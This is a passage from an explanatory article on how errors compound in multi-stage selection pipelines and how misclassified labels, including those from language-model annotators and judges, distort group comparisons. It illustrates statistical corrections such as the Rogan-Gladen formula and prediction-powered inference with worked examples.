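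A second stage that agrees with the first mostly repeats its judgement. In the example with pass rates of 90% and 80%, this stopped the second stage from adding to the gap. With the equal shortlist, it stops the correction from lasting. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest screening for people who are likely to do the job well but whom the manager would tend to overlook. This also raises the expected quality of the people hired, because two different opinions contain more information than the same opinion twice. Such remedies matter because it is unclear how well simpler ones work. In *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues describe the effectiveness of rules requiring a minimum number of interviewees from disadvantaged groups as inconclusive.

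In online recommendation, too, a quick first step picks candidate items and a slower second step ranks them. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) found that if the first step returns an unequal set, ranking the items at random can spread attention less equally than ranking them by relevance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a fix to the first step. Its selection rules have a high probability of keeping enough relevant items from each group, even if the model that estimates relevance is less accurate for some groups.

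When a stage wrongly drops people, the evidence needed to notice the mistake is also lost. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) deals with records that contain later-stage information only for people who got that far. A firm has no interview notes on applicants it never interviewed, so it cannot tell from its own files how many good ones it turned away. Sometimes the final outcome is missing too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the seven-stage hiring process at Barcelona's public employment agency, had to stop at the shortlist because employers did not report whom they hired.

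### Passing every check or passing any

So far, people have had to pass every stage. In some systems one success is enough, as when a student needs only one college place, or when any of three alarms can summon a nurse. Here are the results for three independent checks that each pass 80% of qualified people in group A and 60% in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio of passes, A to B | Ratio of misses, B to A |
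|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Must pass all three | 51.2% | 21.6% | 29.6 points | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Must pass any of the three | 99.2% | 93.6% | 5.6 points | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Requiring people to pass only one of the three checks almost closes the gap, although the few who still miss out are much more likely to be from group B. It also lets through more people who should not pass. If each check has a false positive rate of 5%, 14% of people who should not pass get through at least one check, while almost none get through all three.

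The result for "any" depends heavily on the classifiers making independent errors. Three classifiers all trained on data with little of group B's dialect may well miss the same messages. If they miss exactly the same ones, group B's rate stays at 60% no matter how many classifiers the service adds.

Requiring only one success does not always narrow a gap. Individual fairness requires similar people to have similar chances. For each task, someone must specify a distance between people, such as the difference in their academic ability, and two people's chances may not differ by more than that distance. Dwork and Ilvento prove that every college in a set can meet this requirement while students' chances of getting into at least one of them violate it, even if everyone applies to the same colleges.

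Suppose one student has a 10% chance at each college, a slightly stronger student has a 20% chance, and the colleges decide independently. With one application, the gap is 10 percentage points. With three, their chances of getting into at least one college are 27% and 49%, a gap of 22 points. With ten, they are 65% and 89%, a gap of 24 points. The gap eventually closes, but only after more applications than most students make.

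The gap cannot grow in this way if everyone's chances are good enough. If a set of colleges is fair in this sense and gives every student at least a 50% chance of a place, adding another fair college that accepts every student with at least 50% probability keeps the system fair. A student misses out only if both the old set and the new college reject them, so their chance of missing out is the product of the two rejection probabilities. Since neither probability is above one half, the new gap is at most half the old set's gap plus half the new college's.

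Combining fair decisions about different things can also produce an unfair result. A student may need both a place at a college and enough financial aid to take it up. Even if the college awards places fairly by ability and aid fairly by need, two equally able students can have different chances of attending.

Fair decisions can also produce unfair results when combined. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a web page with room for one advert. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advert 50% of the time. A grocery firm bids for the first person 80% of the time and for the second 20% of the time, and it always outbids the employer. The first person then sees the job advert 10% of the time and the second 40% of the time, though the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ,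 there are fair classifiers that together produce this kind of unfairness, whatever rule chooses between the tasks when both classifiers select the same person.

Their solution is to pick an advertiser at random first and then run only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is picked half the time, both people see the job advert 25% of the time. But the page shows fewer adverts overall, because it stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser does not bid.

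### When treatment depends on who else is left

A stage can also compare people with the others who reached it. For example, a manager promotes the best person on a team, and a planner might visit the most urgent of each day's flagged cases. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan prove that in such pipelines, two stages that each look fair can produce an arbitrarily large gap between similar people.

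The counterexample divides everyone into fixed teams. The first stage picks one team at random, so every person has the same chance of selection. The second stage gives everyone on the chosen team a score of 1 if it is one particular team, and 0 if it is any other. It therefore treats everyone it scores in a given run identically. Yet two people with the same qualifications, one on the favoured team and one on another, get scores of 1 and 0 when selected, which is the largest gap possible.

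This is consistent with the product rule, which compares how the second stage treats everyone who might reach it. Fairness within a team compares only people on the same team, and in the counterexample the favoured and unfavoured people never share a team.

The size of the gap depends on who is counted. Suppose there are ten teams. Counting everyone, a member of the favoured team has a 10% chance of a score of 1 and other people have none, so the gap is 10 percentage points. Among only the people who were selected, it is 100 points. Dwork and colleagues consider the larger figure more relevant when the second stage comes long after the first, as with a promotion years after hiring. They prefer the smaller figure when an interview directly follows a CV screen and only the final result matters.

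Ordinary pay rules can have the same effect, as another of their examples shows. Two teams of five each share out bonuses. Under one rule, each team has a pool of 100, and its best people get the most. Under the other, everyone on a team gets the same amount, which depends on the team's average quality. Four of the ten people are enough to show the problem:

| | Team | Qualification | Share of the pool | Equal bonus |
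|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 35 | 60 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.7 | 25 | 60 |
| Frank | 2 | 0.8 | 57 | 40 |
| George | 2 | 0.6 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank gets far more from the pool because Alice's team has another member as good as she is. George gets more than Bob despite being less qualified. Under the equal bonus, Alice and Bob have the advantage instead.

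A well-meant policy can therefore do harm. Suppose a firm puts its most talented minority employees on the same team so that they can support each other, and spreads its talented majority employees across the other teams. If it then promotes the best person on each team, those minority employees compete with each other for a single promotion. Placing each of them on a weaker team, where they would stand out, avoids this but lowers their pay if bonuses depend on the team's average. A malicious firm could make the problem worse by giving almost every minority employee a slightly stronger majority teammate, and comparing the teams' average quality would not reveal this.

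Dwork and colleagues propose designing the first stage so that it stays fair under many possible second stages. Similar people must have similar chances of being selected, and similar chances of ending up in each kind of cohort of selected people. The designer of the first stage needs a limit on how much a later manager's rule can vary with the cohort a person is in, but does not need to know the exact rule.

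One such limit is that replacing one team member with a similar person must not change the treatment much. Under this limit, the following procedure works for a team of a given size:

1. Give each person a weight between 0 and 1, with similar weights for similar people.
2. Include each person in a pool with a probability equal to their weight.
3. If the pool is large enough, draw the team from it at random. If not, start again.

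The procedure picks people one by one instead of in fixed blocks, so two similar people are about equally likely to end up with any given set of colleagues. But it cannot guarantee a mix of skills, such as three engineers and a designer. Dwork and colleagues have a second procedure for that, which first sets how many people to take from each quality group and then selects fairly within each one. This second procedure is safe only if the later stage's decisions depend on the mix of qualities on a team and not on who its members are.

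Both procedures rely on an agreed measure of how similar any two people are for the task, which few organizations have. Dwork and colleagues also show that with some second stages, no way of choosing the team is fair.

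## What happens when a mismeasured label is treated as a fact?

When a planner counts labels, averages them or puts them into a statistical model, everyone stays in the data, but some people have the wrong label. Under fairly strict conditions, random errors in a numerical variable make relationships look weaker than they are. This is the best-known result about measurement error, but it does not reliably hold for errors in labels.

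### Random error in a number

Suppose a model reads each message and scores how severe the symptoms are. The health service wants to know how much longer a home visit takes for each extra point of severity, so it fits a straight line to its records. The true relationship is

visit length = a + b × X + other influences

where X is the true severity. The service has only the model's score, W = X + U, where U is the error. In classical measurement error, U averages zero and is unrelated to X and to everything else that affects the length of a visit.

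The slope of a line fitted by least squares is the covariance of the score and the visit length, divided by the variance of the score. Since U is unrelated to the visit length, the covariance is still b × var(X). But U does add to the variance of the score, which becomes var(X) + var(U). So

estimated slope = b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

The fraction on the right is the attenuation factor, the true variance divided by the total variance. If the true severities have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, the factor is 4/5, so when each point of severity really adds 10 minutes, the service will estimate 8. This happens because some of the people with very high scores are people the model happened to overestimate. Their visits are shorter than expected for their scores, which flattens the line. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the estimate only gets closer to 8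 minutes.

Random errors in the visit lengths would be less harmful. The estimated slope would still be 10 minutes on average, only less precise.

*Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which concerns diet records, reports that when a single variable has classical error, a test for whether any relationship exists remains valid but misses real relationships more often. Researchers therefore often treat noise as a conservative error, which may hide an effect but will not create a false one.

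### Why a label is different

A yes-or-no label cannot have classical error, because its error depends on the true value, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. If 1 means in need and 0 means not in need, the label for a person in need can only be right or too low, and the label for anyone else can only be right or too high. In group B of the worked example, the average error is −0.40 among people in need and +0.05 among everyone else.

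These errors need not balance. Rearranging the formula for the flag rate, where p is the share in need, shows how they affect a comparison between groups:

flag rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × p

Suppose first that the classifier had the same error rates in both groups, 90% and 5%. The false positive rate at the front would cancel out when comparing the groups, leaving

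gap in flag rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true gap

The multiplier is 0.85, so the true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.5 points. This multiplier works like the attenuation factor. It cannot enlarge a gap, and it reverses one only if the classifier flags people who are not in need more often than people who are in need.

In the worked example, however, the classifier finds only 60% of the people in need in group B, 30 points below its rate for group A. Since 40% of group B is in need, this lowers the group's flag rate by 0.30 × 40 = 12 points. The apparent gap is then 8.5 − 12 = −3.5 points, so group A looks needier.

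If visits are proportional to flags, group B gets 270 of every 575 visits, or 47%, although it has 57% of the need. Out of 200 visits, it would get 94 instead of the 114 it would get in proportion to need. Anyone who checked this division against the flags would find it exactly proportional, because the check would contain the same error as the plan.

The gap does not have to reverse. Here is what happens if group B's true positive rate changes and everything else stays the same:

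| True positive rate in B | Flag rate in B | Apparent gap, B minus A | Compared with the true gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 41.8% | 11.3 points | Larger |
| 90% | 39.0% | 8.5 points | Smaller |
| 75% | 33.0% | 2.5 points | Smaller |
| 60% | 27.0% | −3.5 points | Reversed |

The gap grows if the rate is above about 94% and reverses if it is below about 69%. False alarms also affect the gap. If the classifier found 90% of the people in need in both groups but wrongly flagged 15% of the people in group B who were not in need, the apparent gap would be 14.5 points.

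A low true positive rate also lowers a group's flag rate more if more of its members are in need. If 10% of group B were in need, a 30-point shortfall in that true positive rate would lower its flag rate by 3 points instead of 12.

### Differential and non-differential error

An error is non-differential if, given the true value, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on anything else in the analysis. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* states the condition for a medical study, where the true and false positive rates for an exposure must be the same whether or not the person has the disease. In the worked example, the rates differ between groups A and B, so the error is differential.

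Errors are differential when they depend on something other than the true value. A classifier with rates of 90% and 5% in both groups would therefore make non-differential errors, even though they depend on who is in need.

Differential error can arise from how people report things. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement bias*, give the example of mothers of babies with a congenital malformation, who may overestimate or underestimate their earlier exposures because they know the diagnosis. In the worked example, group B's dialect may cause the differential error.

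Unlike classical error, differential error can create a gap where none exists. If 40% of each group were in need, the classifier would flag 39% of group A and 27% of group B. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* gives a similar example of a drug that has no effect on a disease. Suppose some people have a risk factor that doubles their chance of the disease, and a database records 90% of drug use among them but only 50% among everyone else. People with the risk factor are then overrepresented among the recorded users, so the drug appears to raise the risk of disease by 10%.

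### When non-differential error does not shrink an estimate

Many researchers rely on the rule that non-differential error biases an estimate towards zero. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* repeats the rule but notes exceptions, several of which are likely to occur in pipelines.

One exception arises when an analyst uses the label to adjust for something. Suppose that in both groups, half the people in need and a tenth of everyone else later go to hospital. To find out whether group makes a difference at the same level of need, the analyst compares people with the same flag. Assume the classifier flags 90% of people in need and 5% of everyone else in both groups. Among people without a flag, 11.7% of group A and 12.6% of group B go to hospital. Group appears to matter only because need is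 more common in group B, so a larger share of its unflagged people are in need. With the worked example's actual error rates, the figures are 11.7% and 18.8%, and the analyst would see a 7-point effect of group that does not exist.

*Random measurement error*, a study of risk factors for heart disease, found that measurement noise could weaken a relationship between variables, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on how the variables relate to each other and is hard to predict.

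The rule can also fail when two variables contain related errors. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* mentions studies that take the exposure and the outcome from the same questionnaire. A pipeline in which one language model extracts both variables from the same message has the same weakness, since a message that is hard to interpret may get two wrong labels.

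Labeling errors can also distort comparisons when there are more than two categories. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into low, medium and high urgency, and labels some of the high ones as medium. The medium group now includes people who are worse off, so the difference between medium and low looks larger than it is.

*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that classification errors can make a relationship look stronger when the analyst compares places instead of people. Suppose 10% of people are in need in one district and 40% in another, and hospital admission rates are 2% and 8%. Admissions rise by 0.20 percentage points for every point of need. A classifier that flags 90% of people in need and 5% of everyone else would flag 13.5% of people in the first district and 39% in the second. The gap in flag rates is smaller than the gap in true need, but the gap in admissions is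 the same, so admissions seem to rise by 0.24 points for every point of need. The same errors would weaken the relationship in data on individuals.

Non-differential error reliably shrinks an estimate only in a simple analysis with one mislabelled yes-or-no variable, data on individuals and no related errors elsewhere. Even then, it shrinks the estimate only on average, and a single small study can produce an estimate that is too large by chance.

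### A toxicity classifier in a regression

Social scientists often use a classifier's labels in a regression, which estimates how one variable changes with others. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using 448,000 comments from news sites. People had labelled each comment as toxic or not and noted whether it disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. The researchers then labelled the same comments with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier.

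Perspective labeled 92% of the comments correctly, if the human labels are taken as the truth. But it was more likely to label a harmless comment toxic if the writer had disclosed their race or ethnicity. The correlation was only 0.12, but it was enough to change the results of a regression that predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure. Likes had a small negative effect when the regression used Perspective's labels, and no detectable effect when it used the human labels.

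A second regression used toxicity to help predict identity disclosure. This time Perspective's errors hid a direct relationship between likes and disclosure, even though neither variable came from the classifier. Adjusting for need with a faulty flag creates the same problem.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true answer. A classifier that was right 72% of the time and made errors unrelated to the outcome produced an estimated effect that was too close to zero. A more accurate classifier, right 74% of the time, produced an estimate with the wrong sign because its errors were differential, meaning that it missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms as the outcome increased.

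Researchers seldom dealt with this problem at the time. Of 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used such classifiers, 85% reported a measure of performance such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for misclassification. (Corrections usually require a sample of cases with trusted labels.)

### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of this labelling. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse events than an older one. Three imaginary AI annotators label which of 10,000 patients' records mention an adverse event. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses.

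In this set-up, about 50% of patients on the new drug and 30% of the others have an adverse event. Applying the flag-rate formula to each annotator's error rates gives the apparent gap in the fourth column:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) | Apparent gap (true value 20 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85% | 0.62 | 14 points |
| Misses 25% of events on the new drug, 1% on the old | about 94% | 0.37 | 7 points |
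| Misses 3% of events on the new drug, 30% on the old | about 94% | 1.43 | 27 points |

The least accurate annotator gives the best estimate. The other two are equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils in the United States, in which trained raters scored the children's essays. The programme's estimated effect on social studies writing was 0.44 with the raters' scores, but only 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. A model's agreement with the raters was a poor guide to how close its estimate came to theirs. The model whose scores correlated best with the raters' (0.73) produced a rather modest effect, while Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation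 of 0.65, produced the largest, 0.35.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. With labels from crowd workers, the difference was about 24 percentage points in the officials' favour. Some of the models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it. One was Gemma-3-27B, which had come closest to the human result in the reading study, so a model's success on one task is a poor guide to its errors on another. The crowd workers may have made mistakes on such a subjective question, but the models also contradicted each other, so they cannot all be right.

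It is hard to tell from two studies how common such reversals are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with labels from 18 language models.

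GPT-4o's labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. The average of its error rates in these two cases was 31%. The weakest models reversed the direction of a difference about 16% of the time.

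The false findings are the best evidence that these errors are partly systematic. Labels that Baumann and colleagues assigned at random produced false findings only about 8% of the time, because random labels rarely differ between groups. The models' rate of 26% suggests that they made different mistakes on different kinds of text. The comparison probably exaggerates this pattern, though, because some real differences were too small to reach significance with the human labels, and a model that detected one would be counted as wrong. False findings were most common when the human result was close to the significance threshold.

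The models in that experiment are now old, and error rates fell as models got larger and more capable. Even so, on one task, some labels scored 93% on a common measure of accuracy but led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

The direction of the errors also varies between models. A lenient model, for example, makes an online platform look safer than it is. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as annotators, warns that a researcher who switches models halfway through a project may reverse the conclusion without changing anything else. The same could happen to a planner whose supplier updates the classifier.

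### When the group label is wrong

So far, the errors have been in the label for need, toxicity or some other characteristic, and the analyst has known each person's group. Often the group is also unknown and has to be inferred. American lenders and insurers usually lack data on their customers' race, so auditors infer it with software and compare prices between the inferred groups. The audit is itself a pipeline, in which auditors enter the software's guesses into a regression as if they were facts.

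Xin and colleagues tested this kind of audit on 1,851,858 voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll includes self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same postal area. They also inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and place of residence, using a common method. The method gives a probability for each racial group, but the researchers kept only the most likely group as a hard label.

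Of the people the software labelled Black, 74% were Black, and the paper reports this figure as the software's accuracy for Black voters. But based on the paper's counts, the software correctly labelled only 65% of Black voters and labelled another 32% as White.

These mistakes mix the groups. Suppose everyone paid the average premium for their true group. The people whom the software labelled Black would then pay $2.08 a month more than the average White voter, instead of the true $2.66, because 22% of them are White. The people whom it labelled White would pay $0.37 more than the average White voter, because 14% of them belong to other groups. The gap between the two labels would be $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71, about a third less than the true gap. The table compares this calculation with the gap that an audit would really find:

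| Extra monthly premium compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

For Black voters, the inferred labels made the gap look larger than it was, and twice as large as expected from mixing alone. All three columns cover the same people, so the difference comes from which people the software mislabelled.

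The software tends to label people as members of the most common group where they live. It is therefore more likely to mislabel Black voters in mostly White areas and White voters in mostly Black areas. Premiums depend on the area too, and in these data they tend to be higher where more Black voters live. As a result, the people labelled Black include too many residents of areas with high premiums, whatever their race. The error is differential because it is related to the premium even among people of the same race.

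Xin and colleagues found support for this explanation across the 100 postal areas in their data. The software's errors were larger in areas whose racial make-up was further from the state average. The part of the errors that this difference in racial make-up did not explain was still related to premiums, even after adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment. The exaggeration in the audit also remained after adjusting for these three factors, age and gender. The gap for Black voters was then $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with inferred race.

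The paper also proves that mixing must reduce the overall spread between groups under certain conditions. One is that equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction between any two groups. The paper describes the numbers for Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but the software labelled about 140,000 Black voters as White and only 82,000 White voters as Black. Even if these numbers were equal, the proof would not rule out the exaggeration, because it covers only the effect of mixing.

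The exaggeration may be unusually large in this dataset. Every driver has the same car, credit quality and driving record, so premiums can differ between racial groups only through area, age and gender. Prices that depend more on individual circumstances might be less closely related to the software's errors. Xin and colleagues review earlier mortgage studies, which found that using inferred race overstated some gaps and understated others.

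The direction of the error matters to regulators. In 2023, Colorado drafted a rule that would require life insurers to infer customers' race by the same method and test for racial gaps in approvals and premiums. A gap that was statistically significant and above a set size would trigger further tests. Depending on where the software makes mistakes, such a rule could clear an insurer that has a real gap or lead to an investigation of one that doesn't.

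## Can known error rates be used to correct the result?

If the health service knows how often its classifier is wrong in each group, it can work backwards from the flags to the true share of people in need. Rearranging the flag-rate formula gives the correction, where p is the share in need:

p = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the worked example it undoes the reversal:

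- Group A: (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.255 / 0.85 = 30%
- Group B: (0.270 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.220 / 0.55 = 40%

If the service divides 200 visits in proportion to these shares, group B gets 114 instead of 94. The error rates have to come from a gold-standard sample, a set of cases with labels the service trusts, usually from experts.

### Each group needs its own error rates

Expert labels are expensive, so a service may estimate one pair of error rates for everyone. If its gold-standard sample contains the same number of people in need from each group, the pooled true positive rate is 75%. The corrected shares are then 0.255 / 0.70 = 36% for group A and 0.220 / 0.70 = 31% for group B. Group A still wrongly ranks above group B, and the false gap has grown from 3.5 percentage points to 5. Group B would get 93 visits, one fewer than with no correction.

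When groups share the same error rates, the correction divides every gap between them by the same positive number, here 0.70, so it can widen a gap but cannot reverse it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives how far off a corrected share will be if it uses another group's error rates. In the terms used here, the error is

[p × (own TPR − assumed TPR) + (1 − p) × (own FPR − assumed FPR)] / (assumed TPR − assumed FPR)

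where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For group B this is 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.75) / 0.70, or −8.6 points, and for group A it is +6.4 points.

Fiedler also found a real case, in which the "groups" are two language models. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether their reasoning was correct. The judge approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was really the better of the two by 4.8 percentage points:

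| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judgements | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Sharing the judge's error rates across models made an already wrong estimate much worse, and the interval did not reflect the error. Using separate rates for each model avoided this false confidence but left the estimate too uncertain to be of much use. The judge approved 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so the correction had to divide by a small number, about 0.09, which magnified the uncertainty.

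Checking whether the error rates differ significantly is a weak safeguard. On mathematics questions, the two models performed almost equally well, and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them. Yet correcting the results with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### The price in precision

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is below 1, so it enlarges random error as well as the gap. Even if the service knew the error rates exactly, a corrected share would have 1 / (TPR − FPR)² times the sampling variance of the raw flag rate. The factor is 1.4 for group A and 3.3 for group B, so the correction is least certain for the group that the classifier serves worst.

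Uncertainty about the error rates comes on top. With a flag rate of f among n unchecked messages, and a gold-standard sample of n₁ people in need and n₀ people not in need, the variance is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose an expert labels a random 100 of the 1,000 messages in each group. About 40 of group B's 100 will come from people in need, so the group's true positive rate is estimated from only those 40. The corrected estimate of the share in need then has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points for group A, 14 for group B and 15 for the gap between them. Since the true gap is 10 points, the service could not tell which group was needier.

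*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a study of language models. With 48 labelled cases in each of two experimental conditions, the interval for the corrected difference included zero.

If the service had ignored the classifier's flags and used only the expert's 100 labels in each group, the margin of error for the gap would have been 13 points instead of 15.

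### Many automatic labels and a few trusted ones

Newer methods use the trusted labels to measure the classifier's average error directly, without dividing by anything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

average prediction on unchecked cases − average of (prediction − truth) on checked cases

The second term is called the rectifier. In group B, checking 100 messages would find on average 16 missed cases and 3 false flags. The 27% flag rate is therefore 13 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 40%. In group A, the same check would find on average 3 missed cases and 3.5 false flags, which would lower the estimate by half a point, to 30%.

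The estimate stays valid even when the model is bad because the model's average prediction is added once and subtracted once. If the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population, the two cancel on average, leaving the true average. A bad model does make the estimate less precise. The estimate's variance is the variance of the predictions divided by the number of unchecked cases, plus the variance of the errors divided by the number of checked cases. The second term is usually larger because there are few checked cases.

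With a poor enough model, the result can be less precise than the gold-standard labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

average truth on checked cases + λ × (average prediction on unchecked cases − average prediction on checked cases)

A λ of 0 ignores the model, a λ of 1 gives the original method, and the procedure picks the value that makes the variance smallest. In the worked example the best values are about 0.76 for group A and 0.60 for group B. Here are the 95% margins of error for all four approaches, with 100 checked messages per group:

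| Method | Share in need, A | Share in need, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±9.0 points | ±9.6 points | ±13.1 points |
| Correction with error rates | ±6.7 | ±13.6 | ±15.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 | ±8.7 | ±10.4 |
| The same, with the best λ | ±5.4 | ±7.9 | ±9.5 |

Only the last method would typically separate a true gap of 10 points from zero, and only just.

The ranking of the last three rows holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction with error rates whenever the model makes mistakes in both directions, provided that the checked cases are a random sample. They also tested the methods on sets of 414 to 494 human votes between pairs of chatbots, using a random tenth of the votes as gold-standard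 labels and a language model to judge the rest. On a 100-point scale, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for the correction with error rates and 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned method. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak seem to have added nothing.

### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists usually want a regression, and they may not want to check every kind of document equally often. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, handle both with a method they call design-based supervised learning. It replaces each document's unknown label Y with

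g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

where g is a model's prediction, R is 1 if an expert checked the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher gave the document of being checked. The researcher then runs the regression on these replacement values.

Suppose a study checks one message in ten, and g is 0.2 for an unflagged message from group B. If nobody checks the message, its value is 0.2. If an expert checks it and the person is in need, its value is 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2. Over repeated random draws, the average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1, which is the true label. If the person is not in need, the checked value is −1.8 and the average is 0, again the true label. The average equals the true label for any g, so the model can be biased against one group without biasing the regression in a large sample.

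The correction works only if the researcher knows the probabilities π and none of them is zero. If a service asks its nurses to check only flagged messages, unflagged messages have a probability of zero, and the 160 missed people in group B never enter the correction. If the nurses instead check messages from people who later complained, the researcher doesn't know the probabilities. The service can check unflagged messages more often than flagged ones, as long as it selects them at random and records the probabilities. The method also splits the documents into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted on the others, so that no model is fitted on the answers it has to predict.

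Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model labelled texts as toxic or not with only 57% accuracy, and its raw labels put the share of toxic texts off by 35 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed the bias, and 95% intervals contained the truth 95% of the time. But the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 from using the 100 expert labels alone. On a misinformation task, where the model was 78% accurate, the typical error fell from 5.0 to 4.3, about the same improvement as adding 35 expert labels. For moderately good models, these methods mainly protect against a wrong answer and save only a modest amount of expert time.

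Other corrections fail when errors are systematic. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used simulations to test four corrections, including one of their own, under random and systematic misclassification. Only theirs, which explicitly models the classifier's errors, worked in every case. The others did worst when the outcome was misclassified and the errors depended on another variable in the regression. A service comparing need between dialect groups faces this situation.

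The older correction has one advantage, which is that the gold-standard sample can contain any mixture of people in need and people not in need, because the correction only uses the error rates within each of these categories. Suppose half of group B's checked messages came from people in need, instead of 40%, and nobody recorded how the messages were chosen. Prediction-powered inference would then give 44.5%, while the older correction would still give 40%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found this pattern in human votes between chatbots. When the share of positives in the labelled sample was 30% or 70% instead of about 50%, a method that translated the judge's scores into probabilities was off by 14 points, while the older correction was off by less than 1.

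### Who speaks at city council meetings

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) applies the correction to a real pipeline. One component divides recordings of US city council meetings by speaker, and a language model then decides from the sound whether each speaker is an official or a member of the public. The first component agreed with human listeners on 89.4% of the pairs of clips they compared. The language model was right about 87.7% of 1,761 speakers. Multiplying these figures would count some errors twice, because the language model was checked against human labels for the same audio segments it received, including those the first component had cut wrongly.

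The classifier recognized 77.7% of members of the public and mistook 5.9% of officials for them. Liu and colleagues used this one pair of rates to correct the public's share of speakers in every city and period:

| Comparison | Observed | Corrected | Observed gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockton and Jersey City | 13.4% and 41.4% | 10.4% and 49.4% | 28.0 points | 39.0 points |
| 2020–21 and 2017–19 | 12.5% and 27.4% | 9.2% and 29.9% | 14.9 points | 20.7 points |

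The paper reports that its key comparisons held after the correction and that the gaps grew. They had to grow, because correcting with one shared pair of error rates divided every gap by about 0.72. The false gap in the worked example grew for the same reason when the service pooled its error rates. The growth is real only if the classifier has the same error rates in all the groups being compared.

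In Brockton, correcting for the error rates would probably raise the observed share, from 13.4% to about 15.5%, instead of lowering it. The paper's accuracy figures for the city imply that the classifier recognized 32 of 49 members of the public (65%) and misjudged 9 of 234 officials (4%). Forty-nine people are too few for a precise corrected figure. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because Brockton's was 90.8%, above the average.

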